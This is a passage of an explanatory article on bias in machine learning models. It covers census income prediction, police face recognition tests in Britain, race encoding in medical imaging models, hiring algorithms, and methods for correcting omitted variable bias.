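The two causes are rarely so easy to separate in real data. Chen and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on US census records of 32,561 people to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, leaving sex out of the inputs. The model missed 44.8% of the women who earned that much and 38.8% of the men. It wrongly predicted that 3.3% of the lower-earning women and 11.1% of the lower-earning men earned more than $50,000.

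The gap in false negative rates fell by 40% when the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. Chen and colleagues extrapolated the learning curves to unlimited data and estimated that gaps of about 4 percentage points in false negative rates and 8 in false positive rates would remain. The false negative gap would be somewhat smaller than the one they had measured, and the false positive gap would be about the same.

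Noise probably explains part of what remains. By one estimate, the lowest error any model could reach with these inputs is 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women. Some of this difference arises because more of the men earn above $50,000. A model that always answered "below $50,000" would be wrong for about 30% of the men but only about 10% of the women. The lower overall error rate for women therefore doesn't mean that the model served them better, since it missed a larger share of high earners among women than among men.

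The gap was largest among executives and managers, where the model missed 41.2% of the high-earning women and 15.7% of the high-earning men. In all other occupations, it missed 54.3% of the high-earning women and 46.1% of the high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the inputs explain managers' pay better for men than for women, and that splitting "manager" into finer categories might help. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

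Their other main experiment used the notes that staff wrote about 25,879 intensive care patients at a Boston hospital. A logistic regression, a much simpler model than a deep network, predicted whether each patient would die in hospital, based on the words in the first 48 hours of notes. The model was most accurate for Hispanic patients, who made up about 3% of the total, and least accurate for the mixed category "Other". White patients made up 71%, so the number of examples alone doesn't explain the differences in accuracy. Differences in death rates don't fully explain them either. Hispanic and Black patients died at similar rates (10.3% and 10.9%), but the model's errors for them differed considerably.

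Among patients whose notes mainly concerned cancer, error rates ranged from 12% for Hispanic patients to 30% for patients in the "Other" group. More training data did not reliably lower the error for every group, so Chen and colleagues recommend collecting other inputs for these patients, such as laboratory results and a more detailed medical history. The whole dataset contains only 832 Hispanic patients, so some of these subgroups must be very small, and the exact error rates may be unreliable.

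### Face recognition

People often blame too few training examples when face recognition systems make more errors for some groups, or when speech recognition software makes more errors on certain accents. *Gender Shades* (Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, 2018) made the concern widely known. It tested commercial programs that classified people's gender from photographs and found that they made the most errors on women with darker skin. However, classifying gender is a different task from identifying a person, and results from 2018 are a poor guide to current products.

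Police mostly use face recognition to identify people. The system compares a new photograph with every picture in a database and gives each pair a similarity score. If a score exceeds a threshold, the system returns that picture as a possible match. A false positive occurs when the system returns a possible match for someone who is not in the database.

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, tested the Cognitec system that police forces use to search the Police National Database. NPL's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes searches with photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and police cadets, against about 180,000 custody pictures, which came in equal numbers from Asian, Black and White men and women. Without a threshold, the system put the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The table shows correct matches for people who were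 in the database and false positives for people who were not, at five thresholds.

| Threshold | Correct matches: White | Asian | Black | False positives: White | Asian | Black |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 91.3% | 97.9% | 86.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 96.9% | 99.2% | 96.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 98.7% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| 0.75 | 99.1% | 100.0% | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% |
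| 0.70 | 99.7% | 100.0% | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% |

The averages at 0.80 also hide a large difference between Black women and Black men. The false positive rate was 9.9% for Black women, 0.4% for Black men, and 0.1% for White women.

As the threshold rises from 0.70 to 0.80, the difference between the false positive rates for Black and White subjects in the table falls from 39 percentage points to 5, but the ratio rises from about 4 to more than 100. The latter ratio is very imprecise, because the 0.04% rate for White subjects has a standard error as large as the rate itself. At 0.90 there are no false positives to compare, but the system misses 13% of the Black subjects who are in the database, 9% of the White subjects and 2% of the Asian subjects.

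The system also appears to separate the right face from similar ones less well for Black subjects, so even a separate threshold for each group would leave a gap. In the table, a threshold of 0.80 almost eliminates false positives for White subjects and still finds 98.7% of the people in the database. For Black subjects, a threshold of 0.85 still gives some false positives, and 0.90 gives none but finds only 86.9%.

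In a search of old photographs, a false positive harms the person in the database, whom police may then treat as a suspect. That person usually belongs to the same group as the person in the photograph, so who is harmed also depends on whom police search for. NPL estimated this effect at a threshold of 0.70 by weighting the searches to match arrests in England and Wales. Black women made up 1% of those arrests but 9% of the leading false matches, while White men made up 69% of the arrests and 29% of the leading false matches. When every group was equally common among the searches, Black women made up 37% of the leading false matches.

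### Who chooses the threshold

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police leaders learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision a month after making it. The council and the Home Office refused to disclose the current threshold.

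That drop includes both innocent people and correct matches, because a higher threshold removes some of each. On NPL's photographs, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 reduced the share of correct matches found by only 7 percentage points. Police often have worse pictures, which can also lower the scores of correct matches, so they probably lost more. Judging the decision would require knowing how many of the lost leads had pointed to the right person, which the published figures do not include.

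The Home Office relies on trained officers, who review every match before anyone acts on it. The government's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5* adds that police reissued their guidance and that the government asked the police inspectorate to investigate. The inspectors reported in November 2026 that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on coverage in the Guardian. They also found that some investigators did not know that a match is a lead, not evidence, and that others had uploaded blurred pictures or pictures with several faces, which made the matches less reliable.

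### A replacement with no errors in the test

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from Idemia. NPL tested it on the same volunteers and photographs for its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025). All correct matches scored 3,981 or more, and the highest score for a wrong match was 3,051. Any threshold between these values gives no errors for any group in this test, and so no gap between groups.

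Differences appear again outside this range. At a threshold of 7,727, the system finds 97.4% of the Asian, 95.2% of the White and 92.5% of the Black subjects who are in the database. At 2,010, the false positive rates are 6.3% for Asian, 3.5% for White and 6.6% for Black subjects, though these differences are not statistically significant. The test photographs were mostly sharp and well posed. With blurred photographs, the scores of correct and wrong matches could overlap, which might again make errors more common for some groups.

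Even so, comparing the two systems helps explain the Cognitec gap. Chen and colleagues point out that noise depends on the inputs and not on the model, so it cancels when two models are compared on the same data. Idemia's algorithm made no errors on these photographs, so they must have contained enough information to identify people in every group. The Cognitec system's larger errors for Black and Asian subjects therefore came from how it processed the photographs.

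### Live cameras and the pause in Essex

Live face recognition compares the faces of people who walk past a camera with a watchlist of wanted people. NPL's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used video from five police deployments in London and Cardiff, in which volunteers walked past the cameras about 4,000 times. Corsight's software compared the volunteers' faces with a watchlist of 180,000 pictures.

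At a threshold of 50, there were 21 false alerts, and the rates were 1.71% for Black, 0.20% for Asian and 0% for White subjects. The variation by ethnicity and gender was statistically significant. At 55, a setting that police have used, the variation was not significant, and NPL considers the software equitable at that setting. But three people accounted for all seven of the remaining false alerts, and a test with so few could easily miss a real difference.

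The verdict also depends on the length of the watchlist, because a list one-tenth as long produces about one-tenth as many false alerts. At a threshold of 50 and with a list of 18,000 pictures, NPL expects a false alert for 0.27% of Black women who pass the camera. With a list of 1,800, it expects one for 0.027%. Police guidance suggests a limit of 1 in 1,000 (0.1%), so NPL calls the software inequitable with the longer list and equitable with the shorter one. The ratio between the groups' false alert rates is the same with both lists, so "equitable" here can mean that false alerts are too rare to matter much, even if one group gets more of them.

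Essex Police used the same technology but stopped its live deployments because of potential accuracy and bias risks, as the data protection regulator, the ICO, confirmed in *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, by Wilding and Booth, describes a University of Cambridge study in which 188 actors walked past the force's cameras in Chelmsford. The software recognised about half of those on the watchlist. It recognised men more often than women, and Black participants significantly more often than others.

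False positives were very rare, but four of the six people the software misidentified were Black, compared with a quarter of all participants. If ethnicity made no difference, at least four of the six would be Black about 4% of the time. This is suggestive, but six people is a small sample. Essex Police has since said that it revised its procedures and was confident it could start using the cameras again.

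The main finding in Essex was that the software was better at recognising Black people, contrary to the usual complaint about face recognition. A wanted person who is Black is therefore more likely to be caught than one who is White. The software would also produce more false alerts for Black people if it gave their faces higher similarity scores in general. Wilding and Booth mention "overtraining" on Black faces as one possible reason, whereas people usually suspect a shortage of examples.

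Neither explanation has been established. NPL and the Cambridge researchers measured how often finished products made errors, and such tests cannot show that the training data caused a gap between groups. Too few training photographs of a group could cause a gap, but so could the design of the network, the loss it was trained on or the way the company tuned its scores. To separate these causes, someone would have to retrain the same network on different mixtures of faces with everything else fixed, as Chen and colleagues did with book reviews.

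## How a network recovers a group attribute that was left out

The health-care algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied did not use race as an input, and Chen and colleagues left sex out of their census model, but both still treated the groups differently. Deleting a group attribute, A, seldom removes its influence, because the remaining inputs usually contain proxies, which are inputs or combinations of inputs that reveal the attribute. For example, a postcode can reveal race, and membership of a women's chess club reveals sex. Even a résumé written by a language model may carry signals of gender. Developers can delete the obvious proxies too, but many others are too weak to notice individually.

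### How weak cues add up

Suppose each person's file records a set of yes-or-no details, such as whether they used a certain phrase. For each detail, the answer is yes for 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 2, and the groups are the same size. A guess at someone's group based on one detail would be right 60% of the time, not much better than a coin toss.

Assume that the details are independent of each other within each group. Each one that is present then multiplies the odds that the person belongs to group 1 by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each one that is absent divides the odds by 1.5. For someone with k of n details,

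odds of group 1 = 1.5^(2k − n)

If 15 of a person's 25 details point to one group, the odds that the person belongs to it are 1.5⁵, or 7.6 to 1, a probability of 88%. Guessing the group that most of the details point to is right 85% of the time with 25 details and 98% of the time with 101. Real details overlap, so they add less information, and ten that always occur together are no more informative than one.

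A network does not need an instruction to guess the group. The best prediction, E[Y|X], is already an average of the predictions for the two groups, weighted by how probable each group is given the inputs:

E[Y|X] = P(A=1|X) × E[Y|X, A=1] + P(A=2|X) × E[Y|X, A=2]

In the earlier hospital example, the files record a need for 27% of group 1 and 18% of group 2, and a network with no information about group membership predicts 22.5% for everyone. If the network gets 25 of these details, all unrelated to health, its best predictions average 25% for group 1 and 20% for group 2, which restores more than half of the original gap of 9 percentage points. With 101 details, the gap is 8.4 points.

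If the two group predictions in the formula are equal, the weights make no difference, so recovering the attribute would not improve the network's predictions. Deleting the attribute is therefore safe when it does not help predict the label, but keeping it would also have been harmless in that case. Deleting every input that correlates with the attribute is rarely practical, because test scores and diagnoses often correlate with it and also contain much of the information needed to predict the label.

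### Race in medical images

A medical image has no race column that could be deleted, and deep networks can infer a patient's race from the image itself. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) showed this in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* by training networks to predict the race that patients had reported and testing them on images from other hospitals as well. Radiologists had generally believed that they could not tell a patient's race from an X-ray, and that race therefore played no part in most imaging tasks.

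They measured success by the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the network gives a random member of the group a higher score than a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the calculation above, one detail gives an AUC of 0.60, and 25 combined give 0.92. The networks reached 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

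The researchers then looked for the cues the network was using. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses gave between 0.52 and 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached only 0.65, so these cues do not explain the result. There may be many other cues that nobody has measured.

The researchers also could not find a part of the image to cover up that would stop networks from predicting race. In most cases, networks did almost as well with one ninth of an X-ray as with the whole, and they still did well on images filtered until no anatomy was visible. Race may be harder to predict from other kinds of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks predicted age and sex well from ultrasound videos of the heart, but predicted race less accurately, and their race predictions did not carry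 over well to other institutions. Those networks seemed to infer race from known differences between the patient groups, using them as ordinary proxies.

### A foundation model that missed more disease in some groups

A foundation model is a large network that developers train once on broad data and then use for many tasks. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) mainly examines CheXzero, which learned from chest X-rays and radiologists' reports on them, without disease labels. A doctor gives the model statements such as "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia", and it computes which fits the image better.

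On 666 X-rays from Stanford's CheXpert collection, the model was about as accurate as three radiologists or better, but its underdiagnosis gaps (differences between groups in how often it missed disease) were much larger than theirs. In the larger MIMIC-CXR collection from a Boston hospital, the model more often called sick patients healthy if they were female, Black or aged 18 to 40. It made this error even more often for Black women. Groups with more missed disease also tended to have fewer false alarms.

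Yang and colleagues then tested whether they could predict patients' demographics from the model's internal features. On 480 X-rays, they identified female patients with an AUC of 0.92, patients aged 18 to 40 with 0.94, and Black patients with 0.78. Three other radiologists, looking at the same images, did fairly well on sex, much worse on age and barely better than chance on race. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because the researchers fitted a predictor to the model's features, whereas the radiologists had no training in the task.

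The researchers suggest that this encoding might cause the underdiagnosis. Their data are compatible with that but show only that the same model has both properties.

### Why encoding is not the same as use

A linear probe tests whether a network's features contain information about a group attribute. A researcher freezes the network, takes the features in its second-to-last layer, and fits a simple model that predicts the attribute from a weighted sum of them. A high AUC means that the information is there. However, the network's own output is a different weighted sum of the same features and may leave that information out.

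Suppose a network has two features, h₁ and h₂, that are independent and normally distributed with the same variance. The network's disease score is h₁ + h₂, while h₁ − h₂ is positive for men and negative for women. A probe can identify every patient's sex from the two features, but the disease score contains no information about sex because the sum and the difference are independent.

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) make this argument with a similar example in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*. They contrast that example with a case in which the attribute and the disease depend on the same combination of features, so a model cannot predict one without partly predicting the other. A probe can recover the attribute in both cases, but only the second is a reason for concern.

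Gaps in error rates can also come from differences between the groups in the test data. In the Boston data, 38% of Black patients' X-rays had no finding, compared with 29% of White patients', and the groups differed in age. When Glocker and colleagues resampled the test data to even out such differences, part of the gaps disappeared.

### Erasing the attribute

A more direct test is to erase the attribute from the features and see what changes. For an attribute with two values, the simplest method shifts the features so that each has the same average in both groups. Any weighted sum of the features then also has the same average in both groups, but other traces of the attribute can survive. Suppose a feature is always 0 in one group and is −1 or +1 equally often in the other. A linear probe cannot separate the groups by their averages, but the feature's square identifies the group because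 it is always 0 in the first and 1 in the second.

In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of erasure to 24 patient characteristics, using 230,697 X-rays from the Boston hospital. For six foundation models, they removed one characteristic at a time, refitted a linear classifier for each of ten findings, and measured how much its AUC fell.

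| Characteristic | AUC of the probe | Average fall in AUC for findings after erasure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The models encoded sex better than any other characteristic, yet the classifiers performed almost as well without it. The drop in performance from removing a characteristic depended more on how strongly it was associated with the finding in the hospital's records, which accounted for about half of the variation. This fits the formula above, in which an attribute matters only if it helps predict the label.

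Erasing race also did not close the racial gap in accuracy. The average gap in AUC between the best and worst of four racial groups was 0.071 before erasure and 0.070 after. CheXzero showed the same pattern, with a fall of 0.0013 from erasing race and a racial gap of 0.059.

These results are evidence against the simple explanation that a model recognises race and therefore diagnoses some groups less accurately. They do not rule out all use of race, because a small network could still recover race from the features after erasure, with an AUC of 0.91. Diagnostic AUC can also miss some uses of race. If a classifier lowered every Black patient's score by the same amount, the ranking of patients within each group would stay the same, and so would each group's AUC, but more sick Black patients would fall below the threshold for a diagnosis.

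### What happens to the underdiagnosis gap

In *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) measured errors at the threshold. They sampled 15,000 patients from the Stanford data and trained small networks on the frozen features of two foundation models, BiomedCLIP and RAD-DINO. They then used a method called LEACE, which removes what a linear probe can read, to erase sex, race and age together, and retrained the small networks. The table shows the underdiagnosis gap between the younger patients and those aged 60 to 80, and between Black and White patients, in percentage points averaged over three runs.

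| Group | BiomedCLIP: before | After | RAD-DINO: before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 40 | 16.7 | 5.4 | 13.6 | 10.1 |
| 40 to 60 | 8.6 | 3.5 | 6.9 | 5.1 |
| Black | 9.5 | 4.4 | 10.6 | 9.6 |

For patients under 40, the gap shrank by 11.3 points with BiomedCLIP (95% confidence interval 7.3 to 15.3) and by 3.5 points with RAD-DINO (2.7 to 4.2). The change for Black patients is much less certain. With BiomedCLIP, its confidence interval included zero, so Askari and Golnari report only its direction. With RAD-DINO, the gap barely changed. The gaps for women and for Asian patients were close to zero throughout.

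Erasure lowered the AUC for diagnosis by about 0.02 with BiomedCLIP and 0.01 with RAD-DINO. With BiomedCLIP, the underdiagnosis rate for patients aged 80 and over also went from 2.7 points below the comparison group's rate to 3.5 points above it.

The age result is the best evidence in these studies that encoded demographics can affect whose disease a model misses, but it is limited. Three runs give only crude confidence intervals, and a different collection of X-rays showed different gaps. Erasure was also incomplete, since a nonlinear probe could still predict sex from RAD-DINO's features with an AUC of 0.994. A correction that works at one hospital may fail at another.

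Using age may be justified. Younger patients are less often ill, so an accurate model gives them lower scores for the same ambiguous shadow on an X-ray. If the threshold is the same for all ages, the model misses a larger share of ill patients among the young than among the old. Age is also visible in the heart and lungs themselves, so removing information about age can remove signs of disease.

The "exposure" in the paper's title is the privacy risk that an outsider could work out whether a patient's record was in the training data. In all 72 tests on the Stanford data, this risk had practically no association with how easy the patient's demographics were to read, and erasing the demographics did not reduce it. The risk depended more on the size of the small network, the length of training and how unusual the patient was.

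### Differences that arise at a shared threshold

A model can have the same AUC in two groups but different error rates. Suppose that scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that in group 1 the mean is 0 for healthy patients and 2 for sick patients. In group 2, every score is 0.5 lower. The AUC is 0.92 in both groups. With a threshold of 1, the model detects 84% of sick patients in group 1 and 69% in group 2, and it wrongly flags 16% of healthy patients in group 1 and 7% in group 2. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 for group 2 would make both of its rates equal to group 1's.

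In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested how common this pattern is. They paired each of nine public image networks with each of 13 findings, which gave 117 chest X-ray models. Each model was a simple classifier on frozen features, with one threshold for all patients, set to detect 80% of the positive cases in a validation set. Only the Boston and Stanford data recorded race, and the team analysed them separately.

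None of the 117 models had a statistically significant racial difference in AUC within either hospital, but the false positive rate differed significantly by race in 107 models in Boston and 54 at Stanford. In Boston, the median model's gap between the racial groups with the highest and lowest rates was 12 false positives per 100 X-rays without the finding. At Stanford, it was 6.

Groups with fewer false alarms sometimes had more of their findings missed. In Boston, the racial group with the fewest false alarms also had the lowest detection rate in 60 of the 117 models, compared with about 29 expected by chance. Among Boston patients under 40, the median false positive rate was 13% for Hispanic patients and 28% for White patients, but the models detected 50% of the findings in Hispanic patients and 70% in White patients. The pattern was weaker at Stanford, where it appeared in 48 models,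 compared with 39 expected by chance. Racial differences in the detection rate were not statistically significant in any model at either hospital, so the evidence for this trade-off comes from the pattern across models.

Changing what the image networks had learned made little difference to the racial gap in false positives. The team trained 22 more networks, some on equal numbers of X-rays from each racial group and some on reports without demographic terms, and added one untrained network with random weights. The median gap, averaged over the two hospitals, was 8.9 points with ordinary training data, 9.6 with racially balanced data and 9.3 with random weights. The gap is therefore unlikely to come from race information learned in pretraining. The final classifier could still have learned to shift scores by group, because the team always fitted it to the same kind of labels.

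Some of the racial gap that erasure failed to close in Kim and colleagues' analysis may have been noise. The difference between the best and worst of several groups is never negative, so chance alone makes it positive. In data from the same hospital, Lotfinia and colleagues found a median AUC gap of 0.060 and calculated that chance would produce a gap of 0.046. But a real difference in AUC could have gone undetected, because it typically had to exceed about 0.08 in Boston and 0.065 at Stanford to be significant, even before correcting for the number of models.

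Lotfinia and colleagues recommend examining the threshold before retraining a model, though they did not test separate thresholds. They also stress that hospitals should be analysed separately. When they pooled all patients, 40 of the 117 models had a significant racial difference in AUC, probably because the racial groups came from the two hospitals in different proportions.

### Hiring models that score games

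In a study of hiring, pooling had the opposite effect and hid differences. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses data from pymetrics, which screens job applicants for employers. The data cover 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

Pymetrics had applicants play 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, trust and processing speed. The inputs came from their gameplay and included no name, school or address. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to separate at least 50 current employees in the role from random profiles in its database. The model therefore learned to identify people who play like current employees, and its labels did not record how well anyone did the job.

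Pymetrics aimed to remove bias from every model before use. In a study it funded, outside researchers inspected seven models and found that the training included constraints against adverse impact.

Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90, which is above the four-fifths threshold. Bommasani and colleagues then analysed each position separately, following US guidelines. They counted a position as having adverse impact if its ratio was below that threshold and the difference was statistically significant after a correction for testing many positions. Of the 772 positions with enough data, 82 (10.6%) had adverse impact on Black applicants, and these positions received 26% of Black applicants' applications. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% of positions and 15% of their applications.

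Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' own summary, illustrates the effect of pooling results across jobs with the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Suppose each job has 100 Black and 100 White applicants. The tool recommends 70 Black and 50 White applicants for the warehouse job, and 30 Black and 50 White applicants for the finance job. Overall, it recommends half of each group, but the impact ratio for Black applicants in finance is 0.6. In the real data, only four positions had adverse impact on White applicants, so pooling probably hid the problem mainly by mixing the affected positions with many that had small gaps. New York City's guidance on bias audits appears to allow this pooling across employers.

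Bommasani and colleagues relate their results to earlier work on proxies, but they did not test how well the game data predict race, so the study does not show that the models inferred it. A model could also produce these gaps by giving higher scores for a playing style that is more common in one group. Adverse impact persisted even though race was left out of the inputs and the company tried to remove the impact. The researchers could not see how pymetrics had developed the models, so they cannot say why the company's attempt fell short. One possibility is that the people the company tested a model on differed from those who later applied.

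Race was missing for about 60% of applicants, partly because employers decided whether pymetrics could ask for it. The researchers excluded positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race. They expect the true numbers of affected positions and applicants to be higher, which is likely. But the percentages could be too high or too low if applicants who reported their race differ from those who did not.

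### Rejection by every employer

Bommasani and colleagues also followed people who applied for several jobs. If every position independently rejected applicants at the average rate of 42%, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected by all four. The actual figure was 10%. Among the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4% were rejected by all ten, compared with about 0.02% under the same rough assumption. Using each position's actual rejection rate, the researchers also found more people rejected everywhere than independent decisions would produce.

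Pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one poor session could count against the same person many times. Some employers also shared a model. The researchers had the company score 939 applicants with 495 models, and even the least successful applicant got a recommendation from 52 of them.

For comparison, they analysed an earlier experiment in which Patrick Kline and colleagues sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. Universal rejection in that experiment was about as common as it would be if employers decided independently. But Kline's team designed the résumés to be about equally attractive, whereas real applicants differ in suitability. Even employers who judged independently and well would tend to reject the same weak applicants, so the comparison cannot show how much of the excess comes from sharing a vendor.

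Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, question whether shared algorithms shut more people out of work. If the numbers of jobs and candidates are fixed, sharing one algorithm instead of using many changes which people end up without a job, but not how many. This is a good reply to the claim that sharing raises unemployment, but it doesn't address the harm to someone whom employers keep rejecting because of a shared fault.

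The pymetrics data don't include an independent measure of applicants' ability, a record of whom the employers hired, or later job performance. The researchers therefore cannot say whether the rejected applicants would have done well, or whether a model with less adverse impact would have chosen equally good employees. The finding of adverse impact does not depend on this information. It can be enough to start an investigation under US law, but it does not prove that an employer broke the law.

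## When a cause of the outcome is missing from the input

An input can act as a proxy for any missing variable, not only for a group attribute such as race or sex. If a missing variable affects the outcome and is statistically related to some of the inputs, training assigns its effect to those inputs, causing omitted variable bias. A missing variable unrelated to the inputs only adds noise.

### The bias in a formula

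Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, derive this bias for any network that minimises squared error. They assume that the outcome depends on the inputs, X, and on another variable, Z, and that the two effects add up:

E[Y|X,Z] = β₀ + f_X(X) + f_Z(Z)

Here β₀ is the average outcome in the population. The term f_X(X) is how many points the inputs add to or subtract from the expected outcome, and f_Z(Z) is the same for Z. Both terms average zero over the population.

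A network that receives only X approaches E[Y|X]. Averaging over people with the same inputs leaves the first two terms unchanged, because they are the same for all of them, but replaces the third with its average:

E[Y|X] = β₀ + f_X(X) + E[f_Z(Z)|X]

The last term is the omitted variable bias, the part of Z's effect that the inputs X predict. More data does not reduce this bias, but it is zero if Z has no effect of its own on the outcome or if X contains no information about Z.

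Suppose a network estimates the risk of an alcohol disorder from brain scans. The baseline risk is 10%, men's risk is 10 points higher for purely social reasons, and a scan reveals a person's sex with 90% certainty. Half the population is male. Among people with a healthy, male-looking brain, 90% are men, whose risk is 20%, and 10% are women, whose risk is 10%, so the network learns a score of 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 10 = 19%. A healthy, female-looking brain gets 11%. In the formula, β₀ is 15% and f_Z is +5 points for men and −5 for women, so the bias is 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 5 = +4 points for a male-looking brain and −4 for a female-looking one.

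A healthy male-looking brain scores 19%, 8 points more than a healthy female-looking one, even though nothing in either brain raises the risk. If a real sign of the disorder also added 8 points and were equally common in both sexes, a female-looking brain with that sign would score 19% too.

The scores are correct on average as forecasts for this population, but they are wrong as statements about the brain. They would also become wrong as forecasts if men and women started to drink alike. As with label bias, the biased network does better on held-out cases from the same population, because sex predicts the outcome there too. Jones and Glocker prove that when the test and training data have the same distribution, removing group information that a network would otherwise use also removes information about the label.

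### Direct and mediated effects

The 10 extra points for men are a direct effect of sex, because they do not come from differences in the brain. Sex could also affect the risk through the brain. Suppose a certain brain change adds 20 points, and 30% of men and 10% of women have it. The change then adds an average of 6 points to men's risk and 2 points to women's. This 4-point difference is a mediated effect of sex.

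A mediated effect does not bias the network's estimate, because the network is supposed to detect brain changes. Pfeuffer and colleagues define the mediated part as E[f_X(X)|Z], the average effect of the inputs among people with the same Z, and call the rest of f_X(X) the residual effect. A doctor would normally want both parts, but someone who considers the difference between the groups unfair might want only the residual.

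Many methods, like the erasure methods in the previous section, try to correct a network by making its predictions or features uncorrelated with Z. Pfeuffer and colleagues show that this usually fails to recover the effect of X. One reason is that it removes the mediated part along with the bias. Scores uncorrelated with Z would have to average the same for men and women, even though men have the harmful brain change three times as often.

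It can also leave much of the bias in place. In the first example, which has no mediated effect, the bias averages 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 4 = +3.2 points among men and −3.2 among women. Subtracting these averages makes the scores uncorrelated with sex. The table shows the remaining error for healthy brains, in percentage points.

| | Male-looking brain | Female-looking brain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Man | +0.8 | −7.2 |
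| Woman | +7.2 | −0.8 |

Every entry should be zero, but a male-looking brain still scores 8 points higher than a female-looking brain of the same sex, the same gap as before the correction.

The subtraction works when the input reveals Z with certainty, as when a doctor draws a visible mark next to a suspicious mole before photographing it. Another approach penalises the correlation during training, which stops the network from using traces of Z to predict the outcome. This avoids the leftover bias but still removes the mediated part, and it recovers the residual effect correctly only if the mediated part can be computed from X alone.

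### Refitting the last layer

In ordinary regression, the remedy for omitted variable bias is to include Z in the model as a control variable. With a deep network it isn't enough to add Z to the inputs and retrain everything. If some function of the inputs, g(X), equals some function of the control variable, h(Z), then for any number c

f_X(X) + f_Z(Z) = (f_X(X) + c g(X)) + (f_Z(Z) − c h(Z))

Every c gives the same predictions, so the data cannot determine how much of the effect belongs to X. Large networks are flexible enough to find such a g on a limited training set even when X and Z are unrelated. Statisticians call this problem concurvity.

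Pfeuffer and colleagues avoid most of this problem by fitting far fewer parameters at once. They first train the network on one part of the data without Z. Then they freeze every layer except the last and use the other part to fit a new last layer, with a penalty on large weights, that predicts the outcome from both the network's features and Z. The two parts must be separate because features tuned to the outcomes of particular people would bias a last layer fitted to the same people. To use all the data, they swap the parts, repeat the procedure, and average the results.

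For a new patient, they average the model's prediction over all the values of Z in the training data. In the example, the refitted model would predict 20% for a man with a healthy brain and 10% for a woman with one, so the average is 15%, whichever sex the brain resembles.

They tested the method on simulated images of stripes whose brightness was partly related to Z. With an ordinary network, the bias remained however many images they used, and it was larger when Z had a stronger effect. With the control variable, the error shrank towards zero as they added images, at the same rate whether Z's effect was strong or weak.

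The neuroimaging test used brain scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study, to predict who drank heavily. The team resampled the training data so that age was strongly associated with drinking, then tested the networks on data without this association. The table compares the AUC of these networks on that test set with the AUC of networks trained on age-balanced data.

| Method | Balanced training data | Confounded training data |
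| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary network | 0.702 | 0.614 |
| Network with age as an extra input | 0.708 | 0.612 |
| Erasing age from the features (LEACE) | 0.693 | 0.642 |
| Refitted last layer with age as a control | 0.710 | 0.686 |

The control variable recovered about four-fifths of the accuracy that the ordinary network had lost. Retraining the last layer on age-balanced groups came closest, at 0.672. The test favoured the method, however, because the researchers had created the confounding themselves and knew which variable to control for. They had also made sex predict drinking and treated it as part of the signal, so some of the recovered accuracy may come from recognising sex rather than alcohol's effects on the brain.

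The method assumes that the effects of X and Z add up. It would misstate them if, for example, a brain change were more dangerous in older people. It also requires data in which X and Z can be separated. Let ρ be the highest correlation between any function of X and any function of Z. The squared error in the estimated effect of X can then be as much as 1/(1 − ρ²) times the model's overall squared error, not counting noise. If a scan reveals sex with 90% certainty and contains no other information related to it, ρ is 0.8 and the factor is 2.8. At 99% certainty the factor is about 25, and at full certainty it has no limit. Consistent with this, the estimates in the simulations did not converge when the image revealed Z completely.

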